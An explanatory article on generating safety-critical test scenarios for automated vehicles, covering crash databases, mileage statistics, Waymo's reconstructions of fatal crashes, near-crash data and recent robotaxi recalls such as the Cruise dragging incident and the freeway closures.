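# Generating dangerous test scenarios for automated vehicles without relying on crash records

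## Test scenarios and the rarity of crashes

Scenario-based testing checks how an automated vehicle behaves in dangerous traffic without waiting for the danger to arise on the road. Engineers describe a short traffic situation, stage it on a test track or (far more often) in a computer simulation, and record what the vehicle does. They call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle to distinguish it from other road users. The most important tests for safety are safety-critical scenarios, which end in a crash or a near miss unless the ego vehicle acts well. Researchers have traditionally looked for these scenarios in crash databases, which compile past crashes from police reports or in-depth investigations. However, human drivers caused nearly all of those crashes, and software may fail in other ways. Researchers have therefore built methods that use other starting points, such as an analysis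 of the system's hazards or a computer search for situations in which the vehicle crashes.

### The system and its limits

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated limits. Those limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions in which the system's makers intend it to work. For example, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes crash comparisons for cities that get hardly any snow, and it excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. The comparisons therefore provide no direct evidence of how its cars would perform on a freeway in a blizzard.

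In an automated vehicle, perception software turns raw sensor signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then computes a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering and braking. An error at one stage can carry through to the next. If perception places a motorcycle in the wrong lane, prediction extends the wrong track, and the planner computes a manoeuvre that suits the motorcycle's supposed position instead of its real one.

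Much therefore depends on the sensors, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) sides with those who say cameras alone are not enough. Cameras are usually paired with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The choice of sensors matters for testing because many simulators skip perception and give the planner a flawless list of objects. Such tests need less computing power, but they cannot reveal perception errors, such as placing a motorcycle in the wrong lane.

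### One cut-in at three levels

A scenario describes a road, its users and how they act over a short time, in a form that engineers can run as a test. Engineers write scenarios at three levels of detail.

A functional scenario is a description in words: on a straight, dry motorway, a slower car from the next lane cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range, sometimes with a probability for each part of the range. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter at one value, and only at this level is there something to run. For the cut-in, the lower two levels might look like this:

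| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of ego vehicle | 22–36 m/s | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| Speed of the car cutting in | 15–33 m/s | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Gap as that car enters the lane | 5–60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |

Dividing each of the four ranges into twenty steps gives 160,000 concrete scenarios. Four more parameters, such as the road's grip, the sun's height, and the position and speed of a third car, raise the count to more than 25 billion. Nobody can run them all, and most would be uneventful. Much of the research on generating scenarios is about which few to pick.

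### Measuring danger and damage

Time to collision is the most common measure of how close a situation is to a crash. It is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In the concrete cut-in, the gap is 20 m and the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster, so the time to collision is 2 seconds.

Whether 2 seconds is dangerous depends on the ego vehicle. To avoid contact, it must slow by 10 m/s before the gap closes. The required deceleration is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the remaining distance. A vehicle that brakes at once needs 2.5 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. After a one-second delay, only 10 m remain and it needs 5 m/s². After a second and a half, it needs 10 m/s², about the limit of a modern car on dry asphalt. Half a second of processing time may therefore determine whether a vehicle passes a test, and a scenario that one system handles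 easily may be critical for another.

Time to collision is calculated as if both vehicles will keep their current speeds, so it doesn't account for the risk that one will brake. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, though even light braking by the car in front would cause a crash.

Engineers describe the severity of a collision by delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the crash. Suppose the ego vehicle in the cut-in waits 1.5 seconds before braking and then decelerates at only 8 m/s². It is still closing at about 4.5 m/s when it hits the other car. If the two weigh the same and do not bounce apart, each has a delta-v of about 2.2 m/s, or 8 km/h. If a heavy lorry had cut in instead, the ego vehicle's speed would have changed by nearly the full 4.5 m/s and the lorry's by almost nothing. Waymo describes delta-v as one of the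 most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles, and estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. That share excludes collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A test that records only whether a crash occurred would not distinguish these minor collisions from fatal ones.

### Who starts the conflict

The ego vehicle's role also matters. The initiator is the road user whose action sets off the conflict, and the responder is the one who has to react. In the cut-in, the slower car is the initiator. Being the initiator does not imply legal fault, although the initiator is often at fault.

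Sometimes the responder can do little to avoid a crash. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's account of a collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026, in which an SUV approached a Waymo car from behind at high speed while it was standing at a red light, swerved across two lanes and hit its rear corner. Any planner could have done little to prevent that collision. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own software in their place. It reports that the software avoided every crash in the initiator's role and 82% in the responder's. A difference is to be expected, because a system that keeps to the speed limit removes the cause of many crashes when it replaces the driver who began them, whereas a responder depends on the time and space that others leave. A set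 of tests that mostly puts the ego vehicle in the initiator's role will therefore make it look safer than it is.

### Replay and closed loop

Simulators differ in how other road users behave while the ego vehicle drives. In the simplest kind, the replayed simulation, every other road user repeats its movements from a recorded drive exactly. This works as long as the software under test does roughly what the original driver did. If the software brakes earlier than that driver when another car cuts in, the car behind keeps following its recorded path and hits the ego vehicle from the rear. The simulator then logs a crash that an ordinary driver in the car behind would have avoided by braking.

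In closed-loop simulation, other drivers respond to the ego vehicle's actions. For example, the car behind may slow, or a car cutting in may give up the attempt. This requires a model of how people react, and the results are only as good as that model.

The same difficulty affects simulated sensor signals. When a system that uses camera images leaves the recorded route, it needs images from its new position, which the recording doesn't contain. Waymo notes that methods which reconstruct scenes purely from recorded drives break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the original.

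### The arithmetic of road miles

Dangerous test scenarios have to be generated because driving on real roads produces evidence of safety too slowly. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculated how much driving would be needed. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and first asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

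Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F, the fleet must drive so far that a system at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so the expression simplifies to n = −ln(0.05) / F. The numerator is 3.0 and F is 0.0000000109, which gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

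That is the easiest case because it assumes a perfect record. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it, would take 11 billion miles. More common events require far fewer miles. For reported injuries, Kalra and Paddock put the required distance at 3.9 million miles without an injury.

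When they wrote, Google's test fleet (the forerunner of Waymo) had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. In February 2026 Waymo reported a total of nearly 200 million driverless miles. The latest total published with crash data is 271.3 million, through June 2026, and Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the company had passed 300 million by the end of October. This mileage is ample for comparing injury rates. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77 on comparable streets, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

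Waymo's 300 million miles are not enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, as the company itself says, even though they exceed RAND's threshold of 275 million. That threshold applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo's has at least one if any involvement counts. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August, when a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

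Such a death arguably has little to do with the software, and the units are also a problem. The figure of 1.09 divides all road deaths by the miles of all vehicles, so a death in a two-car crash counts once against the mileage of both cars. An operator that counts every death involving one of its own cars applies a stricter rule to itself. Waymo illustrates the difference with national figures for crashes of all kinds in 2022, when there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The national average is also not a fair benchmark for a city taxi service. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

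A more serious problem is that the formula treats F as a constant. Developers keep changing the software, and miles driven by last year's version are only indirect evidence about this year's. If they restart the count at each release, they will never reach 275 million miles. Pooling all releases, as Waymo does in most of its safety research, gives the average of several systems, one of which may have had a fault that the others lacked. Waymo defends pooling by arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would reduce statistical power, and it says it assesses each new release separately before deployment. This is a reasonable defence, but it means that the evidence for a new release's safety comes from something other than road miles.

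A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raised a different objection to the RAND approach. Developers already know something about a vehicle before they put it on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to their confidence. It can add a lot. In an invented example, earlier testing justifies 90% confidence that a system causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate, and leaves a 10% chance that it is three times worse than people. A hundred million miles without a death would cut that 10% to about 0.5%. The example is simplified, because it rules out every rate in between, including "slightly worse than human", which is the hardest to exclude. It also depends on the initial 90%, which before deployment can come only from analysis and tests.

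### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Such tests serve two purposes, and a method that suits one may be useless for the other. The first is to find failures. An engineer who wants to know whether the cut-in can make the planner fail needs only one concrete scenario in which it does, and can search for it with any method, however biased. The fault is real even if that scenario is rare in traffic, though its frequency affects the priority of the repair.

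The second purpose is to estimate how often failures occur. A set of test crashes is of little use for this by itself. Five hundred failed cut-ins might all be variations on an event that happens once in a billion miles, or on one that happens every week in every city. To turn them into a rate, the tester has to know how often real drivers cut in at those speeds and gaps. Statistical methods can shorten testing by making dangerous events more common in the test than on the road and then correcting for the difference, but the correction requires the same knowledge of real traffic.

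## What crash databases record and what they leave out

Crashes are included in a database because of their outcome, such as a death or a car being towed. Five sources appear often in research on scenario-based testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, runs the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) and the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS). The German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS) sends investigators to the scene. The fifth, the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), recorded the everyday driving of American volunteers, some of whom crashed. Almost all the drivers in these sources are human, and regulators collect separate reports on crashes of automated vehicles.

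| Source | How a crash gets in | Evidence about the last seconds | Severities that dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | Somebody dies in a crash on a US public road | Coded description | Fatal crashes only |
| CRSS | Police report the crash and it falls into a national sample | Coded description | No injury or slight injury |
| CISS | As for CRSS, but at least one passenger vehicle needs a tow | Speed from a recorder in the car, for some crashes | Mostly severe |
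| GIDAS | A crash in or around Hannover or Dresden injures somebody | Reconstructed movements, for some crashes | Mostly severe |
| SHRP2 | A volunteer crashes a car that carries recording equipment | Continuous video, radar and speed | Mostly minor |

FARS covers every fatal crash on American public roads since 1975. *The Road Has Already Told Us Where It’s Dangerous. Are We Listening?* (2026), an article by Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, gives the total as more than a million. Each record includes the road, the light, the weather and the crash's general layout. But whether a crash is fatal depends on the people in the car as well as on the driving. A side impact that kills a frail passenger may only bruise a healthy one, and FARS would include only the fatal crash.

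CRSS is a sample of police-reported crashes. Its records for 2016 to 2018 cover about 150,000 crashes and represent roughly 20 million, or about 130 crashes per record on average. Coders note what each vehicle was doing beforehand, what made the situation critical and what the driver did to avoid the crash. *Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2022) uses these codes to study 39,850 two-vehicle crashes at intersections. Nobody had an apparent injury in 52.5% of them, and 0.4% were fatal. The codes give the order of events but not the vehicles' paths. For example, they can show that a car turned left across oncoming traffic, but not how far away the oncoming car was.

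CISS and GIDAS cover fewer crashes in more detail. CISS investigators document the scene and the damage. Where they can, they also read the car's event data recorder, which stores its speed over the five seconds before a crash. GIDAS has added about 2,000 crashes a year since it began in 1999. For some of these, engineers work out how the vehicles moved during the five seconds before the crash and store the result in the Pre-Crash Matrix, which covered 9,729 crashes by February 2018.

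Researchers did not have to reconstruct SHRP2's crashes, because cameras, radar and other instruments were already recording when a volunteer crashed. Between 2010 and 2013, more than 3,000 drivers covered almost 80 million km (about 50 million miles) and had more than 1,000 crashes. Most were minor because, at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, drivers travel nearly twice that distance on average for each death.

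### Gaps in the records

Minor crashes are the most obvious omission. Drivers who scrape bumpers often settle between themselves, and a crash without a police report cannot enter CRSS or CISS. Investigators are also less likely to study minor crashes in depth, as Wu points out in *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios* (2026), a doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The missing crashes matter when comparing human drivers with an automated fleet. Waymo reports many collisions that barely changed either vehicle's speed, and few of those would probably have reached a police database if both drivers had been human.

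The inclusion rules shift the mix further, and a skewed mix distorts the estimated benefit of a safety system. Suppose an emergency brake prevents 90% of minor rear-end crashes and 50% of severe ones. If four in five real crashes are minor, it prevents 82% of the total. In a database where four in five are severe, it appears to prevent only 58%. Analysts can correct for this by giving some crashes more weight than others, but only for kinds of crash that the database contains, so they often need more than one source. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) takes the vehicles' motion from in-depth cases and uses official statistics, which lack that motion, to scale the result up to a whole region. Wu combines SHRP2, CISS and GIDAS to cover rear-end crashes from light contact to fatal impact.

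Most records contain no measurement of how the vehicles moved before impact. Wu counted only 113 of 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS with recorder data from both vehicles. With data from one car, an analyst knows how that car moved but has to infer its distance from the other. Most recorders also sample slowly, and only 0.4% of cases have five or more readings a second. At one reading a second, two cars closing at 10 m/s come 10 m nearer between readings, half the gap in the concrete cut-in described earlier.

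Analysts who reconstruct a crash fill gaps in the record with assumptions. Suppose the damage to a car indicates that it hit a stationary lorry at 15 m/s, but nobody knows whether the driver braked. If the car held a steady speed, it was 75 m from the lorry five seconds before impact. If it was travelling at 20 m/s and braked at 7 m/s² just before impact, it was 98 m away. The damage would look much the same in both cases, but an automated vehicle would face a different test in each. Wu warns that reconstructed scenarios may depend more on the software and the analyst's assumptions than on the real event, and uses only the more robust values from GIDAS, such as each vehicle's hardest braking.

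### From a record to a test

One way to turn crash records into tests is to sort them into types. In 2007 Wassim Najm and colleagues published a typology for NHTSA that divided American crashes involving cars and other light vehicles into 37 pre-crash scenarios, such as running a red light or approaching a stopped vehicle. They defined each type by how the vehicles were moving and what made the situation critical. They meant the typology to guide research on crash-avoidance systems for human drivers, but its types also suit automated vehicles as functional scenarios, which are scenarios described in words.

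A crash type does not specify the numerical details of a test scenario. *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), which combines simulated road users with a real vehicle, took its scenarios from an NHTSA report on pre-crash events, including jaywalking and red-light violations. It used hand-written paths for every simulated road user, designed so that the vehicle would crash if it took no evasive action. The difficulty of each test therefore came from the developers' choices rather than from crash data.

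Reconstructing a particular crash requires inventing fewer details. Waymo's study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained documents for 92 and dropped one of those because the road had since changed.

The remaining 91 crashes involved 166 road users, counting only the first two parties to collide in each. Waymo's software could replace only drivers of light vehicles without trailers. That ruled out replacing 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, four cyclists, four drivers of heavy vehicles and two drivers of cars with trailers, although they could still appear as the other party. Another 19 road users could not be replaced because Waymo had no suitable map or the speed limit was above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes, with 52 initiators and 39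 responders to replace.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, when available, recorder data. Its staff did not know who would run the simulations or why. Where the evidence did not show when a traffic light had turned amber, the Waymo team simulated the change at every relevant moment, in half-second steps. If any of these simulations ended in a collision, the team reported the one with the highest predicted injury.

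Replacing the driver with Waymo's software is difficult because the two may drive at different speeds. Suppose the driver was 20 mph over the limit when another car ran a stop sign. Waymo's software keeps to the limit, so if it started from the same spot, it would reach the junction after the other car had gone and avoid the crash only because of timing. Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted its starting point so that it would arrive at the moment of collision if it drove normally and did not react. They started it far enough back that the other car was beyond its sensors' range. The other car then held its course without braking or swerving, which makes the test stricter than real traffic, where drivers often react before impact.

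The usual five seconds of data can be too short for such a replacement. Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which slows for the vehicle ahead. If a simulation switches it on five seconds before a crash, it may not have time to settle at its normal speed and following distance. On a real road, it would have slowed earlier and might have avoided the emergency.

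In the responder's role, the software failed to avoid seven of the 39 crashes. Scanlon and colleagues report that it reduced the severity of four and made no difference to the other three, in which another vehicle hit it from behind. The four were left turns across its path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%. In *Replaying real life* (2021), a public summary, Waymo says the software avoided or mitigated every crash except those from behind, which does not distinguish between these two results.

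The software got a perfect score as initiator largely because it is designed not to run red lights or drift out of its lane, which many of the drivers it replaced had done. Its results as responder are more informative, but they also include easy cases. Of the 32 crashes it avoided in that role, 20 required neither hard braking nor sharp steering. A fatal crash is therefore not necessarily a difficult test for the software, and it may not be difficult for an attentive person either. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, later compared the software with a model of an attentive driver. The model removed 84% of the serious-injury risk, and the software removed 93%.

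Waymo's team ran each case five times and kept the worst outcome, which guards against randomness in the software but not against errors in the reconstruction, since each crash was reconstructed only once. The sample is also small, at 72 crashes. Scanlon and colleagues chose local crashes over a far larger national database because the mix of crashes differs by place. Fatal crashes in the Phoenix area involve pedestrians more often and a single vehicle less often than in the rest of the country, and Chandler has more collisions with crossing traffic than the cities around it. The researchers also warn that judging the software by these crashes alone would risk tuning it to them.

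Engineers can create more scenarios from a small sample of crashes by varying the details. Applied Intuition proposes using each crash as a template for thousands of versions in which, for example, the car is faster or the pedestrian slower. Song and colleagues vary the surroundings instead. They grouped their intersection crashes into 55 types of sequence and fitted a statistical model that gives how often each type occurred in rain, in darkness or at a traffic light. Their variations are therefore based on recorded frequencies. When engineers choose a new speed freely, the original crash record does not show how likely the resulting scenario is.

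### Near-crashes as a substitute

Many countries have no detailed crash reconstructions. Near-crashes, in which road users narrowly avoid a collision, are much more common than crashes and easier to record. In *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022) tested whether near-crashes could replace crashes in assessing automatic emergency braking, which brakes when the driver fails to.

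The researchers used 134 rear-end crashes on German motorways, from the Pre-Crash Matrix, as the standard for judging artificial crashes made from two sets of recordings. One set was 131 near-crashes from SHRP2, and the other was 378 episodes of ordinary driving from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways. In each episode the car in front had braked, and the researchers created a crash by holding the following car's speed constant from that point on, as though its driver had fallen asleep.

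The artificial crashes had much lower impact speeds than the real ones. At the start of the event, the two cars' speeds differed by no more than 10 km/h in 75% of the SHRP2 cases and 89% of the highD cases, but in only 13% of the real crashes. In more than half of the real crashes, the car in front had braked little or not at all. It was already slow or stationary, for example at the end of a traffic jam, and the other car ran into it at speed. Footage of cars following one another at similar speeds contains few such situations.

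Olleja and colleagues then gave the following car one of two braking systems. The basic system brakes as soon as braking is about to become too late. The other also waits until the driver could no longer steer around the obstacle comfortably, which should reduce unnecessary braking. These are the crashes that remained:

| Source of crashes | Total | With the basic system | With the system that waits |
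|---|---|---|---|
| GIDAS, real crashes | 134 | 22 (16%) | 34 (25%) |
| SHRP2, from near-crashes | 131 | 12 (9%) | 20 (15%) |
| highD, from ordinary driving | 378 | 11 (3%) | 41 (11%) |

The shares of crashes avoided in GIDAS (84%) and SHRP2 (91%) are fairly close, and the 2022 paper calls them similar. But the share that remained was nearly twice as high in GIDAS (16%) as in SHRP2 (9%). Olleja later advised against generating crashes in this way from near-crashes or everyday driving. Near-crashes may still be good enough for choosing between two designs, since the basic system prevented more crashes with all three data sources.

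Near-crash records also help researchers estimate how often a system brakes unnecessarily, which they cannot do from crash records. Drivers had resolved all 131 near-crashes themselves, but the basic system intervened in 28 of them. Some of those interventions may have been reasonable, because the situations were dangerous.

Part of the difference between the real and the artificial crashes comes from the choice of data. GIDAS includes a crash only if someone may have been hurt, which leaves out the mildest ones. The SHRP2 near-crashes happened in another country and on all kinds of roads, many of them at low speed. The comparison with highD is cleaner because both sets come from German motorways, and it showed a larger difference. A more realistic driver model would not have removed that difference, because a sleeping driver is close to the worst case and one who looked up and braked late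 would have produced even milder crashes.

### The case for crash records

The main argument for crash records is that the events in them happened and their consequences are known. Applied Intuition contrasts these records with synthetic scenarios, which reflect the assumptions of the engineers who wrote them. Its examples from FARS are useful because they are ordinary. Pedestrians over 65 die disproportionately often while crossing roads in daylight, at moderate vehicle speeds, and the most common fatal crash for cyclists involves an overtaking vehicle. An engineer imagining a difficult test might think first of fog or a child behind a parked van. However, the company goes too far when it says that each record contains enough information to construct a simulation. A record has enough detail to recreate the setting, but not the movements, which somebody still has to supply.

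Crash records also make it possible to check how closely generated crashes resemble real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, a generator that draws on real crashes and divides each into four stages: a driver forms an intention, becomes aware of the risk, reacts and collides. Its developers compare the stage lengths, reaction times and braking force in its generated crashes with those in real ones, and report a closer match than competing methods achieve.

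Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, point out that automated vehicles will share the road with people in most of their planned uses and will still encounter human errors, such as sudden lane changes and running red lights at high speed. Waymo therefore draws on human crashes and near-crashes for its collision-avoidance tests, in which the software must respond to a conflict that another road user starts. It adds situations from its own test driving and from engineers' knowledge of the system and the area where it will operate.

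The argument is weaker when the automated vehicle initiates the crash. Human drivers often cause crashes because they are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, but software will cause them for other reasons.

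## Failures that human crash records do not show

The claim that human crash records miss automation's failures can mean any of three things, and each calls for a different approach to testing. A situation may be new to the roads, so that nobody could have crashed in it, and engineers have to imagine it from scratch. Software may also fail in a familiar situation in a way that people do not. Engineers can take such a situation from crash records and look for what makes software fail there. Or other road users may behave differently around an automated vehicle, which makes the traffic near it more dangerous. To study those reactions, engineers need data from roads where automated vehicles already drive.

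Many of the best-documented failures are known from recalls. For a driverless taxi, a recall is usually a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect that the operator repairs with a software update. Nearly all the faults behind these recalls appeared in situations that human drivers have faced for decades, so the claim holds mainly in its second sense.

### A second movement after a crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) released. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that report and from a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired.

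The taxi's software first failed almost five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian. Its predicted paths for her and the other car were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the fact that two other road users might hit each other. After the car hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided any contact. The software sent the command to brake about half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

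An engineer could have designed a test for the first part of this crash from human crash records, since drivers have knocked pedestrians into neighbouring lanes before, but what the taxi did next is harder to find in those records. It came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and set off again a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had programmed it to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision, a stable stop where another crash is less likely, which in this case meant pulling over. The collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, the taxi's own body had largely hidden the pedestrian from its lidar, and a mapping error also contributed to the movement. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The taxi reached 7.7 mph and stopped only because one of its wheels was slipping. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

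Human drivers have dragged pedestrians too, but Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Even the most detailed crash records would have helped little in designing a test for this, because event data recorders and Germany's Pre-Crash Matrix mainly cover the five seconds before a collision. A scenario rebuilt from them ends at the collision, which is when Cruise's most distinctive failure began. Imagination was not a reliable substitute either, since Koopman notes that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a crash as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

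Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense, so Koopman points to a functional insufficiency, in which the parts work as intended but the design is inadequate for the situation.

### A pickup towed backwards

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a traffic lane and a centre turn lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the software incorrectly predicted where the pickup would go in both cases because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions.

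Waymo does not describe the calculation, but the software probably relied on vehicles travelling roughly the way they point, as they nearly always do. It would then predict that a pickup angled across a lane will leave the lane. A person sees that the truck is towing the pickup and knows that the pickup will follow it.

An engineer might have found collisions with towed vehicles in human crash records, but would have had no particular reason to create a test with the towed vehicle facing backwards. A human driver who scraped this pickup would probably have been looking elsewhere, so an engineer reading the record would have thought to test attention. The collision might not have appeared in a database, because it was so minor that the tow truck did not stop.

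### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

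People also drive into floods, so an engineer who studied their accidents would propose a flooded road as a test. But these drivers have often failed to see the water in the dark or misjudged its depth, so the obvious test would measure whether the vehicle can detect deep water. Waymo's car did detect the water but then responded wrongly. A useful test would have to continue until the car either stopped or entered the flood, and include fast roads as well as slow ones.

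The flooded-road case is the weakest evidence that automation fails in its own way, because some human drivers also recognise the danger and go ahead. Waymo's filing does not give a cause, so it is hard to know how similar the two failures are. Waymo immediately responded by keeping its cars away from places and weather in which they might meet a flooded high-speed road. This narrowed the operational design domain but left the cars' response to deep water unfixed until a final remedy was ready.

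### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. The flood recall had also covered many of these vehicles. The chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the spring events, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the counts for the autumn.

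| Date in 2026 | Events | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | 1 | A car passed ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| April 19 | 5 | Cars did the same in Phoenix |
| May 18 | 7 | Cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| June 16–29 | – | Waymo updated the software on all affected cars |
| October 1–November 6 | 8 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |
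| November 9 | 3 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes |

According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the signs, while those in the Bay Area either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the latter case, a car may detect the cones correctly and still drive between them because its software ranks something else as more dangerous. People can make a similar mistake when they swerve to avoid an animal and hit a tree.

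An engineer could have found the work-zone setting in crash databases, which record whether a crash happened in one. A typical scenario drawn from them might have an inattentive driver running into the cones or a queue of slow traffic. Software that is never inattentive could pass that test easily. To expose the prioritization error, the test also needs another hazard on the open part of the road, close enough to compete with the closure for priority.

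The June update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones a higher priority, but the problem continued. In early November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all traffic on a freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as reported in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn events and was still developing a repair at the end of November.

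A second recall that month concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind it, in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. The description is short, but the collision resembles part of the Cruise crash, where the software lost track of a person who was still there. Waymo had finished updating its cars by November 6, before it filed the recall.

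### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove past while the children's crossing signals were still on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault.

Waymo had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On August 20, 2025, it released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With that method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way. The priority feature had not caused this dangerous behaviour until Waymo combined it with the new prediction method.

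People pass stopped school buses so often that Waymo's safety board compared its cars with human rates before deciding on the recall. An engineer could have thought of a school-bus test without crash data. But human drivers who pass a bus illegally are typically impatient or have not noticed the signal, and a test based on that behaviour might end as soon as the vehicle stopped. Waymo's cars would often have passed that test. It had to run long enough to show whether they stayed stopped.

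Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. It finished distributing the repair to 3,067 vehicles on November 17, but incidents continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating two from January 2026 in Austin, Texas, along with similar ones there. The case was still open in September.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair. The rate per mile could still have dropped, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the repair was much longer and the fleet kept growing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's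 *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query has not yet produced a finding, and the later incidents may have a different cause.

### Why one fault repeats across a fleet

All cars running the same release of an automated driving system share its faults, so any of them may fail when it meets conditions that trigger a fault. Human drivers also make the same mistakes as one another, but each driver makes them separately.

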